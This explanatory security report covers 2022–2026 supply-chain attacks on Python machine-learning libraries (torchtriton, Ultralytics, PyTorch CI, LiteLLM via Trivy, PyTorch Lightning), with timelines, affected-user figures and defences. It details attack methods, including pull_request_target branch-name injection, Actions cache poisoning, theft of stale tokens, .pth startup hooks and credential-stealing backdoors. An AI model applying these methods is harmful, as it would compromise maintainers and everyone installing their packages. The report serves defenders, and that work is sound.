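| Situation | PyTorch's index | PyPI | Version installed |
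|---|---|---|---|
| pip before the attack | 2.0.0 | None | 2.0.0 |
| pip during the attack | 2.0.0 | 3.0.0 | 3.0.0 |
| pip with the owner's placeholder | 2.0.0 | 0.0.1 | 2.0.0 |
| Package tied to PyTorch's index | 2.0.0 | 3.0.0 | 2.0.0 |
| pip with the real file's hash | 2.0.0 | 3.0.0 | 2.0.0 |

A team that first recorded hashes on December 27 could have recorded the malicious file's hash and kept installing that file. Hashes are also awkward for nightly builds, because every new build needs new hashes and somebody has to decide whether the new files are safe.

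### Whether the attack still works in 2026

With its default settings, pip still installs a package from PyPI if the version there is higher than the one on a second index the user has added. Brabban confirmed this with a set of test packages in *How to get pwned with --extra-index-url*. The attacker needs a package name that nobody has claimed on PyPI.

Stufft's 2023 proposal would have changed this by making installers stop with an error if two indexes offered a package with the same name, unless the indexes declared that the packages belonged together or the user had chosen an index. Python's packaging community accepted it provisionally, and PyPI added support for it, but neither pip nor the newer installer uv implemented it. In *Proposal*, a 2026 discussion of whether to abandon the plan, a PyPI administrator reported that project owners had mostly misunderstood the feature. Only 13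 of their 880 entries pointed to another package index. The proposal was formally rejected that spring.

uv takes a different approach by default, which Sarahan calls "index priority". It searches the indexes in order and considers only the first one that lists the package at all. If PyTorch's index comes first, uv installs the real 2.0.0 and never considers the stranger's 3.0.0. The price is that users may miss a newer, legitimate release on a later index. The order also offers no protection if the first index lacks the package, and Sarahan recommends that installers stop with an error when they cannot reach an index, rather than try the next.

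In January 2026, a contributor proposed similar behaviour for pip as an opt-in setting (Ashutosh0x, 2026, *Implement --index-strategy to mitigate dependency confusion*). Participants in the discussion of Stufft's proposal also described index priority as planned for pip, but PyPA, the group that maintains pip, does not list it among the highlights of version 26.2 (*Announcement*, 2026).

pip has gained another defence that could have helped in 2022. It can ignore files uploaded after a given date, and since version 26.1 users can give that limit as a number of days, according to PyPA's *Announcement* of that release. A seven-day wait would have excluded the fake torchtriton, which PyTorch discovered within about five days. But a week's wait defeats much of the purpose of a nightly build, and as a participant in the *Proposal* discussion noted, PyTorch's own index does not publish upload times.

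## Ultralytics, 2024: a build pipeline poisoned to steal computing power

In December 2024, an attacker tampered with the automated build of Ultralytics, a popular Python library for training and running image-recognition models. Four releases on the project's own PyPI page carried code that installed a cryptocurrency miner. Users could avoid the fake torchtriton, which an outsider had published under the real package's name, by tying each package to one index, but that would not have protected Ultralytics users.

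PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) divides the four releases into two rounds. The attacker inserted malicious code into the first two while the project was building and publishing them, then uploaded the other two directly, using an old publishing token that the project had not revoked. The times below come from Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) and from PyPI's audit log, as reproduced in Gooding's *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (2024).

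| Version | Published (UTC) | Removed (UTC) | Time on PyPI | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | December 4, 20:51 | December 5, 09:15 | 12 h 24 min | Project's build pipeline |
| 8.3.42 | December 5, 12:47 | December 5, 13:47 | 1 h | Project's build pipeline |
| 8.3.45 | December 7, 01:41 | December 7, 10:08 | 8 h 27 min | Old publishing token |
| 8.3.46 | December 7, 02:27 | December 7, 10:09 | 7 h 42 min | Old publishing token |

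PyPI offered at least one malicious version for a total of just under 22 hours. The number of machines that ran the miner is unknown. ReversingLabs put the package's downloads at about 60 million, but that is a cumulative total across all versions. PyPI does not count versions 8.3.43 and 8.3.44 among the malicious releases, although OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024) marks them as affected.

### How a stranger ran code in the project's build

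Ultralytics keeps its source code on GitHub and uses GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI/CD system, to check contributions and publish releases. A project defines each automated task, and the event that starts it, in a file called a workflow. One such event is a pull request, a proposed change to the code. Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open one on a public repository.

GitHub normally withholds a project's secrets from workflows started by an outsider's pull request. For tasks that need more access, such as labelling the request or correcting its formatting, GitHub offers a separate trigger called pull_request_target. Workflows started this way run with the project's own access token and secrets, and can use the main branch's build cache (GitHub, 2026). They are safe only if they never execute anything the outsider wrote.

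Ultralytics used this trigger for a workflow that corrected the formatting of proposed changes. The workflow copied the name of the contributor's branch, which the contributor chooses, into a shell command. On December 4, an account called openimbot opened two pull requests from branches whose names contained a command. The runner executed that command, which downloaded and started a script.

The script copied secrets out of the runner's memory. *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor* (Woodruff, 2025) lists the workflow's access token, a token for the project's bot account, a token for the build cache and a PyPI publishing token. PyPI refers readers to the analysis by Woodruff, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, for details.

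According to Snyk, the security researcher Adnan Khan had reported this type of flaw in the same Ultralytics component on August 14, 2024. The maintainers fixed it that day, but another change reintroduced it ten days later.

### How the build cache carried the miner into a release

The formatting workflow did not publish releases, so the attacker needed a way to reach the workflow that did. The build cache provided it. Build jobs need the same outside packages every time, and GitHub lets a job save such files for later jobs to restore. Jobs on the same branch share a cache, and as *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026) points out, a job started by pull_request_target counts as running on the main branch. The attack then went as follows:

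1. The pull request started the formatting workflow, which ran the command in the branch name.
2. The attacker placed tampered files in the cache that pip used.
3. The release job started and restored the cache to save time.
4. The tampered files ran during the build and added malicious code to the package.
5. The release job published the package to PyPI as a normal Ultralytics release.

Khan had described this technique seven months earlier in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024). The cache made workflows that ran strangers' code dangerous even when they had a read-only token and no secrets. Khan had been setting such workflows aside as harmless while searching for vulnerable projects. According to Gooding, Khan used the technique to reach the deployment secrets of several well-known projects, including Google's Angular web framework.

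Woodruff thinks the attacker also used the bot's stolen token to start the first malicious release. The bot's account triggered that release, and somebody had removed a condition that allowed only Glenn Jocher, the founder of Ultralytics, to publish.

Jocher triggered the next release, version 8.3.42, which was meant as a safe replacement for the malicious one. But ReversingLabs reported that the maintainers had not found where the tampering took place, and the new build contained the same malicious code.

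### What a review of the source code would have missed

The malicious code was in the files on PyPI but never in the public repository, according to OSV. It entered the package during the build, so reading the library's source on GitHub or scanning it for malware would not have revealed the miner. Comparing the finished package with the source can reveal this kind of tampering. A user reported a mismatch between the two on December 5, almost nine hours after the first malicious release.

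However, the attacker got in through a weakness in workflow files that anyone could read, and the two odd branch names were visible in the project's list of pull requests. Woodruff maintains a free tool, zizmor, that detects this type of mistake in workflow files. A project that reviews its workflows as strictly as its library code has some chance of catching such a flaw.

Jocher's security advisory called the incident a sophisticated attack that "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". Woodruff disputed both points. The attacker had used a ready-made script to exploit a publicly known weakness, and the pipeline had issued valid signed records of where the first two packages were built. Those records were accurate, but they couldn't show that the build had been compromised. The last two releases had no such records, which helped investigators see that the attacker had switched to another route.

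### The token that still worked

After the first round of the attack, Ultralytics paused its automatic releases and published version 8.3.43, but it left an old PyPI token active. PyPI thinks the token may have dated from before the project adopted Trusted Publishing, which gives the pipeline a short-lived token for each release. The project no longer needed the old token, but anyone who had a copy could still use it to publish.

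On December 7, about 36 hours after version 8.3.42 was removed, the attacker used the token to upload 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. Khan wrote in the project's GitHub discussion that Ultralytics should treat all its secrets as stolen and replace them, and was "shocked" that it had not done so immediately.

It is unclear when the attacker obtained the token. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* says the attacker used the cache because the pull request could not reach the publishing credentials directly. Woodruff, however, lists the PyPI token among the secrets that the formatting workflow exposed. If Woodruff is right, the attacker could have uploaded malicious packages from the start, without using the cache. Perhaps the attacker preferred releases that looked normal, or only noticed the token later.

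### Why the attacker chose a miner

The malicious code downloaded XMRig, a widely used mining program, and set it to mine Monero, a hard-to-trace cryptocurrency. According to OSV's entry, this happened when a program created a YOLO model, the type of image-recognition model Ultralytics is known for. ReversingLabs found the code from the second round of the attack in a different file, which Python normally runs as soon as a script imports the library.

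The attacker has not explained why they chose mining, but it has practical advantages. It brings in money without further work, whereas stolen credentials have to be sorted, tested and then used or sold. Many people also get Ultralytics through hobbyist software, such as add-ons for the image-generation program ComfyUI, and their computers may not hold any credentials worth selling. The attacker broke in with a ready-made script and may have wanted a way to profit that was also ready-made.

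But mining is easy to notice. Google Colab, a service that runs Python notebooks on Google's machines, bans mining and automatically checks for it. Less than three hours after the first release, a Colab user reported a blocked account. Other users saw their processors running at 100%. Such a load stands out on a personal computer but might go unnoticed on a busy training cluster.

A credential stealer could have copied a training machine's tokens within seconds and left the machine running normally. Woodruff said "we got very lucky" that the attacker did something fairly harmless and noisy. ReversingLabs noted that the attacker could have used the same route to deliver a backdoor.

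### The PyTorch demonstration of 2023

A year before the Ultralytics attack, the researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan had shown that an outsider could get into the build system of PyTorch, a much larger framework. They took control of several of PyTorch's build machines, reported the problem to Meta in August 2023 and published their method in January 2024.

PyTorch used self-hosted runners, so they did not need a poisoned cache. GitHub's own runners give each job a fresh machine. Self-hosted runners are a project's own machines, which may keep files and running programs from one job to the next. DevClass' *Spotlight on GitHub self-hosted runners again* notes that GitHub advises public projects against using them, because a stranger's pull request may run on the same machine as trusted work.

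By default, GitHub requires maintainers to approve workflows only for people who have never contributed to the project. The researchers corrected a typo in PyTorch's documentation, and after the maintainers accepted the correction, their next pull request ran without approval. It installed a remote-control program on three self-hosted runners. The researchers then waited for one of PyTorch's own jobs to run on a machine they controlled and copied the job's GitHub access token.

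With tokens obtained in this way, they:

- added Stawinski's name to the title of a PyTorch release on GitHub, to prove that they could alter releases
- obtained tokens for two PyTorch bot accounts, with access to more than 93 repositories
- obtained AWS keys that could write to a storage bucket containing PyTorch releases

An attacker with this access could have put a malicious copy of PyTorch on the project's GitHub release page or in the AWS bucket. The researchers did not know who downloaded PyTorch from that bucket, so they could not tell how far a malicious file would have spread. They also believed they could add code to PyTorch's main branch by having one bot account propose a change and another approve it, but they did not try. They did not report obtaining the credentials for PyTorch's PyPI page.

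Meta told the researchers in October 2023 that it considered the problem mitigated. They disagreed, and after further messages Meta paid them a $5,000 bounty, according to SecurityWeek. Another researcher, Marcus Young, had broken into one PyTorch runner earlier that year.

PyTorch later set out its build security rules in *Document CI/CD security philosophy*. The document does not mention the demonstration, but several of the rules would block parts of it. Pull requests from people outside the project need approval before they can run workflows. Jobs that build or upload releases must use disposable runners. PyTorch keeps its PyPI upload credentials out of GitHub's secret store, so someone has to complete each release by hand. It also stopped treating GitHub's release page as a safe place for finished packages, since anyone with write access can replace them.

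PyTorch applied less strict rules to some of its testing. Some runners that test new code still keep running between jobs, and test builds still share a cache to save time. PyTorch accepts that outsiders might tamper with these builds and forbids publishing them. PyTorch's *Security Policy* for version 2.6.0 contains the same rules.

### Why the build systems of training frameworks attract attackers

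An attacker who controls a framework's release pipeline can reach everyone who installs the next version, including people who never chose the framework. Within two days of the first malicious Ultralytics release, users had reported the problem to at least three other projects: a ComfyUI add-on, a comic-translation program and a tool for animating portraits.

The build machines are also valuable in themselves. Much of PyTorch's code can be tested only on GPUs and other specialised hardware, which the PyTorch project calls "a lucrative target for resource misuse". Projects also have a reason to keep and reuse their own runners, because setting up a new GPU machine for every test is slow and expensive. An ordinary Python library can avoid this problem by running its tests on GitHub's disposable machines.

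### Defences for the release pipeline

The table shows how four defences would have affected each attack.

| Defence | Ultralytics, December 4–5 | Ultralytics, December 7 | PyTorch demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never run outsiders' input in a privileged workflow | Blocks the way in | Blocks the theft of the token, if it happened there | No effect, since an ordinary workflow was enough |
| Build releases without a shared cache | Keeps the tampered files out | No effect | No effect |
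| Use disposable runners | No effect, since the cache outlives the runner | No effect | Ends the intruder's access with the job |
| Delete old publishing tokens | No effect | Blocks the upload | No effect |

Building without a cache is slower because the job must fetch or compile everything again. PyTorch accepts slower builds for releases but uses a cache for tests. This is sensible for most projects, since they publish far less often than they test.

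Isolating the release job limits the damage from mistakes elsewhere. Sviatoslav Sydorenko, who wrote the tool that many projects use to publish to PyPI, advised Ultralytics to move publishing into its own workflow with only the permissions it needs. PyPI (2025) also recommends requiring a person to approve each release. Approval could have stopped the bot from publishing 8.3.41, but it probably would not have stopped 8.3.42, because Jocher started that release believing it was clean.

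Disposable runners are worthwhile only if they are wiped completely. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* recommends destroying the runner's environment after every job, keeping sensitive data off the machine, and requiring approval for all outside contributors.

Old tokens are the easiest problem to fix, but they are still common. After the Ultralytics attack, PyPI proposed looking for tokens that go unused while a project publishes by other means. In November 2025, investigators found still-valid PyPI tokens in GitHub repositories compromised by Shai-Hulud, a campaign aimed mainly at JavaScript packages. PyPI revoked them and found no sign of misuse.

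GitHub left its Actions cache open to this kind of poisoning for another year and a half. In May 2026, attackers used the same method against TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). On June 26, GitHub announced in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) that workflows outsiders can trigger may now read the main branch's cache but not write to it. This restriction would have blocked the cache poisoning at Ultralytics but not the theft of the bot's token. With that token, the attacker could have changed the release workflow itself.

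Users can't fix a library's build pipeline, but they can delay upgrades. All four malicious Ultralytics versions were gone from PyPI within 13 hours of being uploaded, so a one-day waiting period would have excluded them. pip now has an option to ignore recent uploads, which can enforce such a delay.

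## LiteLLM, March 2026: credentials stolen through a security scanner

In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, a library even more popular than Ultralytics, by tampering with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran during their builds. According to the developers, the tampered scanner gave the attackers the project's PyPI publishing token. On March 24, the attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that contained a credential stealer. TeamPCP had been breaking into exposed Ray dashboards since December 2025.

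### What LiteLLM does and how it enters training work

OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI providers each have their own interface for sending requests to their models. LiteLLM replaces these with a single interface to more than 100 providers, according to eSecurity Planet's *TeamPCP Compromised LiteLLM in AI Supply Chain Attack*. A developer can load it as a library or run it as a proxy, a server that forwards a whole team's requests. Either way, LiteLLM needs a provider's key to send requests to that provider, so a shared proxy may hold every AI key a company owns.

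LiteLLM sends requests to existing models rather than training new ones, but training work now involves many such requests. A team that fine-tunes a model may compare it with other companies' models, use a larger model to write synthetic training examples, or use another model to grade the fine-tuned model's answers. These steps often run on the same machines as the training, or on machines with access to the same storage.

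Other packages can also install LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) names the experiment tracker MLflow and the library DSPy, which is used to build and tune programs that call language models. Users install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

### How the attackers got the publishing token

Trivy is a free tool from Aqua Security that checks code and container images for known vulnerabilities. The attack passed from Trivy to LiteLLM in these steps:

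1. On February 27, an intruder exploited a Trivy workflow that used pull_request_target, the same GitHub trigger as in the Ultralytics attack, and stole credentials.
2. On March 1, Aqua replaced the credentials it knew about, but did not cancel all the old ones at the same moment. At least one account remained open to the intruder.
3. On March 19, TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy.
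4. LiteLLM's CI/CD system installed Trivy without pinning it and ran the malicious version.
5. The malicious scanner copied LiteLLM's PyPI token from an environment variable.
6. On March 24, the attackers used the token to publish LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

The account of the first two steps comes from CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026), which draws on Aqua's own. It is unclear who carried out the February theft. SOCRadar blames an automated program called hackerbot-claw. Wiz researcher Rami McCarthy, who tracks the campaign in ramimac.me's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026), says this is false and names a different GitHub account.

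The attackers' code searched the runner for credentials and then started the real scan, so a build could finish normally. If the code could not send the credentials to the attackers' server, it tried to create a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and upload them there, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026).

Many projects run Trivy through a ready-made GitHub component and choose the component's version by a tag, such as "0.34.0". Anyone with enough access to the repository can move a tag to different code, and TeamPCP moved 76 of the component's 77 tags to malicious code. A project that had specified one version could still get that code unless it had pinned the component to the hash of an exact revision.

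LiteLLM's build ran on CircleCI, a different CI/CD service, and did not depend on those tags. CloudSEK reports that the build installed Trivy with apt, the standard installer on Debian and Ubuntu Linux. The malicious release had also reached Trivy's Debian packages.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, names three weaknesses in the company's pipeline. The Trivy scanner was not pinned to a fixed version, every step shared one environment, and that environment held permanent publishing credentials for PyPI and two container registries. Fixing any one of the three might have stopped the theft. For example, Trivy did not need the publishing credentials, and it could not have stolen them if it had run in a separate environment that did not contain them.

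Nobody has yet published the log of the CircleCI job that ran the malicious scanner, or a record tying the stolen token to the upload. CloudSEK's first report (2026) stated that LiteLLM's build system published the malicious versions, but LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes a direct upload that bypassed the build system. CloudSEK later told The Hacker News (2026) that the two accounts covered different stages of one attack. A direct upload fits the evidence better, because LiteLLM's GitHub repository contained no release matching either version. Python's official advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), also describes a token exposed through Trivy, followed by two uploads.

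### How the startup hook worked

In version 1.82.7, the malware was in the code for LiteLLM's proxy server. It ran when a program loaded the proxy, so a script that used LiteLLM only to call models would not normally have triggered it.

Thirteen minutes later, the attackers published 1.82.8, which added a startup hook. Whenever Python starts, it reads every .pth file in site-packages, the folder where it stores installed packages. These files mainly tell Python where else to look for libraries, but they can also contain lines of code, which Python runs immediately.

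Such a hook is useful to an attacker targeting training jobs because it runs even in jobs that never import LiteLLM. If a team installed LiteLLM only for an evaluation script, a training script that used the same Python installation would still trigger the hook. Training launchers commonly start a separate Python process for each GPU, and each process would trigger it again.

Installing LiteLLM 1.82.8 with pip was probably not enough by itself to run the malware, although FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* claims it was. Python reads .pth files as it starts, and pip is already running when it installs the new file, so the malware would usually have to wait for another Python process to start. On a busy machine, that might take only seconds.

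### The bug that exposed the attack

The hook started a second Python process to run the malware. That process also read the hook and started a third, and so on until the machine ran out of memory or processing power. Programmers call this a fork bomb. The attackers had no obvious reason to want one, since it made the credential stealer easier to notice.

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, published an engineer's detailed log of the attack in *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026). At 10:58 UTC, six minutes after LiteLLM 1.82.8 appeared, a plugin in the engineer's code editor installed it as a transitive dependency. About 11,000 Python processes slowed the laptop severely, and the engineer forced it to shut down at 11:09. The malware had begun to install its backdoor two minutes earlier, but the backdoor file was still empty.

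The engineer then investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant. Claude first attributed the processes to ordinary programming tools, possibly including itself, and wrote that the suspicious command was "not malware". The engineer kept asking questions, and at 11:40 they found the malicious file. At 11:58 they downloaded 1.82.8 again inside an isolated container, confirmed that it was still on PyPI, and reported it to PyPI.

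The engineer's project had an older, safe version of LiteLLM. The editor plugin ran in a separate installation and fetched the newest version, so pinning the version in the project made no difference.

Somebody also tried to bury the warning by flooding the public discussion on GitHub with hundreds of bots, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). The project owner's account closed the discussion as "not planned", which FutureSearch took as a sign that the attackers controlled that account as well as the PyPI token. McCarthy found that 76% of the bot accounts had also flooded earlier discussions of the Trivy attack.

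SOCRadar argues that the malware would have stayed online much longer without the bug, which is plausible but hard to test. On March 27, TeamPCP published two malicious versions of Telnyx, a library for phone calls and text messages, with a different payload. PyPI received the first report after 1 hour 45 minutes, compared with 1 hour 19 minutes for LiteLLM, but by then many researchers were watching for the group's next attack, which may have sped up the report.

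### The malware's three parts

Trend Micro divides the malware into a credential search, a program that spread through Kubernetes, and a lasting backdoor.

The malware copied environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. It also requested the machine's cloud credentials from the metadata service, which the fake torchtriton package of 2022 was not reported to do. It encrypted the stolen data with a random key, encrypted that key so that only the attackers could recover it, and sent both to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. Torchtriton had contained its own decryption key, but in this attack an investigator who recorded the traffic could not read the stolen data.

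Kubernetes, which runs containers across a cluster of machines, can give each container a token for sending commands to the cluster. If the malware found a token, it tried to read every secret stored in the cluster. It then tried to break out of its original container by starting a new one on every machine, with administrator privileges and access to the machine's whole file system. On a shared training cluster, one infected evaluation job could in principle expose every other team's credentials and checkpoints.

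The malware can do little with a token that cannot read secrets or start privileged containers, and most training scripts need neither permission.

The backdoor was a small program that the malware registered as a Linux system service called "System Telemetry Service". It regularly contacted the attackers' server and ran whatever program it found there. Uninstalling LiteLLM did not remove the backdoor, so Datadog advised victims to rebuild important systems from clean copies, as well as replace every credential the malware could reach.

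CloudSEK notes that public reports do not show how often the backdoor or the spread through Kubernetes succeeded. FutureSearch found no trace of the malware in its cluster, but its infected machine was a Mac, and the malware's Kubernetes code looked for a token in a place that exists only on Linux.

### Who escaped because of pinning

Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made container for running the proxy, were not affected because the image pinned its dependencies to exact versions and did not install the malicious packages from PyPI. Anyone who built their own image that day without pinning LiteLLM's version could have included the malware.

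LiteLLM's build environment also held credentials for publishing Docker images, and the scanner could read them. If the attackers had replaced the official image, the pinned dependencies in the old one would not have protected anyone who downloaded the new one. CloudSEK found no evidence that they tried, although they had done this to Trivy on March 22, when they used stolen credentials to publish two malicious images on Docker Hub.

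FutureSearch checked the version requirements of all 2,337 PyPI packages that directly depended on LiteLLM. The table shows whether each kind of requirement allowed the malicious versions.

| Requirement for LiteLLM | Example | Packages | Malicious versions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any version | 283 | Yes |
| Minimum only | 1.80 or later | 1,388 | Yes |
| Upper limit above 1.82.8 | 1.0 or later, below 2.0 | 383 | Yes |
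| Upper limit below 1.82.7 | 1.0 or later, below 1.82 | 74 | No |
| One exact safe version | 1.80.0 | 209 | No |

88% of the packages allowed the malicious versions. Library authors usually allow a range of versions because two libraries that require different exact versions of LiteLLM cannot share an installation. The team that runs the finished program can protect itself with a lock file, which records an exact version and hash for every package, including indirect dependencies. A lock file made before March 24 would have kept the malware out even if every library on the list had loose requirements.

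PyPI also recommends waiting a few days before installing new releases. In late July, GitHub added a three-day wait to Dependabot, its tool for updating dependencies, partly in response to TeamPCP's attacks, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026).

LiteLLM separated its tests, security scans and publishing, and adopted Trusted Publishing, which replaced the permanent PyPI token that the attackers had used. Trusted Publishing does not stop a compromised pipeline from publishing malware, as the Ultralytics attack had shown.

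### How many people the attack affected

PyPI's timeline shows that the malicious versions were online for 2 hours 32 minutes, from 10:39 to about 13:11 UTC. LiteLLM said about 40 minutes, and most news reports repeated that figure, but the FutureSearch engineer's download at 11:58 rules it out. PyPI's figure is also more reliable because PyPI runs the registry. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives a later end time of about 13:38.

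FutureSearch counted only 46,996 downloads of the malicious versions because it wrongly assumed they were available for just 46 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the full period. That is about 780 a minute, compared with a normal rate of roughly 1,700 a minute for all versions, and PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was latest.

As with torchtriton, download counts don't show how many victims there were, and the malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the proxy. The larger figures in news reports are harder to interpret because they combine LiteLLM with the rest of TeamPCP's campaign.

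| Figure | What it measures | Part of the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 119,000 | Downloads of the two malicious versions | LiteLLM |
| 500,000 | Stolen credentials, as estimated by police | Whole campaign |
| 1,000 | Organisations potentially compromised, as estimated by police | Whole campaign |
| 2,500 | Organisations that CloudSEK linked to captured files | Mostly Trivy |
| 434,000 | Captured files | Mostly Trivy |

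Soon after the attack, reports such as Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* (2026) linked the figure of 500,000 stolen credentials to LiteLLM. When Australian police announced the arrest of two alleged members of TeamPCP in August, they estimated that the campaign as a whole had enabled the theft of more than half a million credentials and at least 300 GB of data, according to the transcript in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026).

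CloudSEK's estimate, also from August, is based on files that the attackers captured and that CloudSEK obtained from confidential sources. The company, which sells monitoring for AI systems, announced "434,000 CI/CD pipelines potentially exposed". It later told The Hacker News that the number referred to captured files and transfers, not separate pipelines. It also warned that the 2,500 organisations were not all confirmed victims. Volkswagen, for example, is listed with 2,242 pipeline runs and no secrets.

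SOCRadar then examined the dates in 2,188 of the organisations' records. In 2,085 (95%), the attackers had begun collecting data before March 24, the first day anyone could have installed the malicious LiteLLM. These organisations must have been first exposed in another way, most likely by running Trivy. The other 103 first appear on March 24. Some of the 2,085 may have been hit again through LiteLLM, so it could have had more than 103 victims, but the data give little support to headlines that blamed LiteLLM for all 2,500.

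Some victims are confirmed. The European Union's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, concluded with high confidence that the attackers got into a European Commission cloud account through Trivy and took 91.7 GB of compressed data. The security company Checkmarx said that intruders used credentials stolen through Trivy to get into its code repositories. Mercor is the best-known victim of the malicious LiteLLM versions.

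### Mercor and the training data of AI laboratories

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, writers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). The tasks such a company gives experts, and the rules they use to grade answers, can reveal which abilities a customer is trying to improve in its models and how.

Mercor confirmed a breach at the end of March and linked it to LiteLLM. The company said it had moved quickly to contain the incident and had hired outside investigators. Lapsus$, an extortion group, then claimed to have Mercor's data. The Record put the claimed amount at hundreds of gigabytes, while later reports put it at about four terabytes. According to *Mercor's 4TB Data Heist*, Lapsus$ listed 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database, and about three terabytes of files that included video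 interviews and scans of contractors' passports.

McCarthy describes TeamPCP as a broker that sells access to Lapsus$ and other groups, which would explain how one group's malware led to another group's extortion attempt. Neither Mercor nor the investigators have published the steps between the malware and the extortion attempt, such as which credential the malware stole and what that credential gave access to.

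Mercor's customers took the possibility of stolen training secrets seriously. Meta paused its work with the company, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), which cites WIRED. Particle.news' *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack* reported that OpenAI continued its projects while checking whether the breach had exposed its training data. Anthropic also investigated, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), and a class action over the breach covers more than 40,000 people.

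According to Fortune, reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects were unconfirmed. Most of what Lapsus$ listed was Mercor's own software and its contractors' personal information. The case is good evidence that a supplier can put several laboratories' training data at risk at once, but weaker evidence that anyone stole a laboratory's training methods.

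### Whether the attackers were singling out AI

KrebsOnSecurity describes the March attack as "targeting AI infrastructure", and CloudSEK expects more attacks of this kind because AI gateways connect to so many other systems. Besides LiteLLM and exposed Ray clusters, TeamPCP's reported targets include packages from the French AI company Mistral and, according to Bansal, Xinference, a tool for running AI models. The LiteLLM malware read the environment variables that usually hold OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

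That last point is weaker evidence than it seems, because the malware copied every environment variable it found. Datadog's and FutureSearch's descriptions of the malware mention no search for model weights, datasets or checkpoints, which an attacker mainly interested in AI would have had good reason to look for.

The rest of the campaign looks much more general. TeamPCP also targeted the security tools Trivy and Checkmarx, Telnyx, the password manager Bitwarden, and packages from the business-software company SAP (Aviatrix, 2026). Dream's *TeamPCP* (2026) describes the group as financially motivated and also counts more than 66 JavaScript packages among its targets.

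TeamPCP's methods also suggest opportunism. In the days before the LiteLLM attack, the group released a self-spreading program among JavaScript packages. The program stole publishing tokens, worked out which packages each token could change, and infected those. The infected packages included 28 from a maker of insurance software, apparently because one of the stolen tokens could publish them. In May, the group offered $1,000 to whoever carried out the largest supply chain attack with its code, and scored entries by the infected packages' download counts, with no extra points for AI software.

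TeamPCP got LiteLLM's token opportunistically, since LiteLLM was one of many projects that ran the malicious scanner. It is less clear why the group chose to use that token. Either LiteLLM's popularity or the number of AI keys its users hold would have been reason enough. One of the arrested men, who the FBI alleges led the group, told KrebsOnSecurity that he had left just before the LiteLLM attack, so his account may not settle the question.

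On current evidence, TeamPCP probably went after popular packages it could get into, some of which were AI libraries. Teams that train models would still face a high risk from such a group because they use popular tools and often install the latest versions, and their machines hold credentials that sell well whatever the thief was looking for.

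## PyTorch Lightning, April 2026: a compromised library inside a training job

On April 30, 2026, five weeks after the LiteLLM attack, someone uploaded two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning to PyPI. People install this library, made by the company Lightning AI, specifically for training. It handles the routine parts of a PyTorch training program, such as dividing work among GPUs and saving checkpoints. Versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of its main package, "lightning", started a credential stealer whenever a program imported the library.

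### How the malicious versions reached PyPI

Lightning AI normally publishes its packages through GitHub Actions. *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, by Costa of the security company Safety, compares the last clean release with the malicious ones.

| | Clean release, January 30 | Malicious releases, April 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 2.6.1 | 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 |
| Release page on GitHub | Yes | No |
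| Packages uploaded | lightning and two sibling packages, within five seconds | lightning only |
| Python version used for the upload | 3.9.25 | 3.14.3 |
| Version of the build tool setuptools | 80.10.2 | 82.0.1 |

The newer setuptools is weak evidence by itself, because a pipeline can pick up a new build tool in three months. The missing sibling packages are stronger evidence, because one job builds all three packages and an attacker who had taken over the pipeline would probably have published them all. Someone who held only a publishing token for lightning could have uploaded that package from any computer.

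Snyk's *lightning PyPI Compromise* (2026) similarly concludes that the attacker almost certainly used the pipeline's PyPI token directly. The pipeline logged in to PyPI with this permanent token, which was stored in GitHub.

Costa and Snyk disagree about whether version 2.6.2 had a tag, the label that marks a release in the source code. Costa found none. According to Snyk's more detailed account, a maintainer created the tag on March 19, but the release job failed before publishing the package. On April 20, a user asked why 2.6.2 was missing from PyPI. Anyone waiting for that version had little reason to be suspicious when it appeared. Version 2.6.3 had no tag.

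The attacker apparently also had access to pl-ghost, a GitHub account that Lightning AI used for automated tasks. At 12:40 UTC, about five minutes before 2.6.2 appeared on PyPI, pl-ghost created a randomly named branch in another Lightning AI repository and deleted it within seconds. Snyk links this pattern to malware that checks where it has write access. Over the next hour and a half, the account closed four public warnings about the attack. The first stayed open for 13 minutes and the last two for about 80 seconds each. A maintainer first replied at 14:11.

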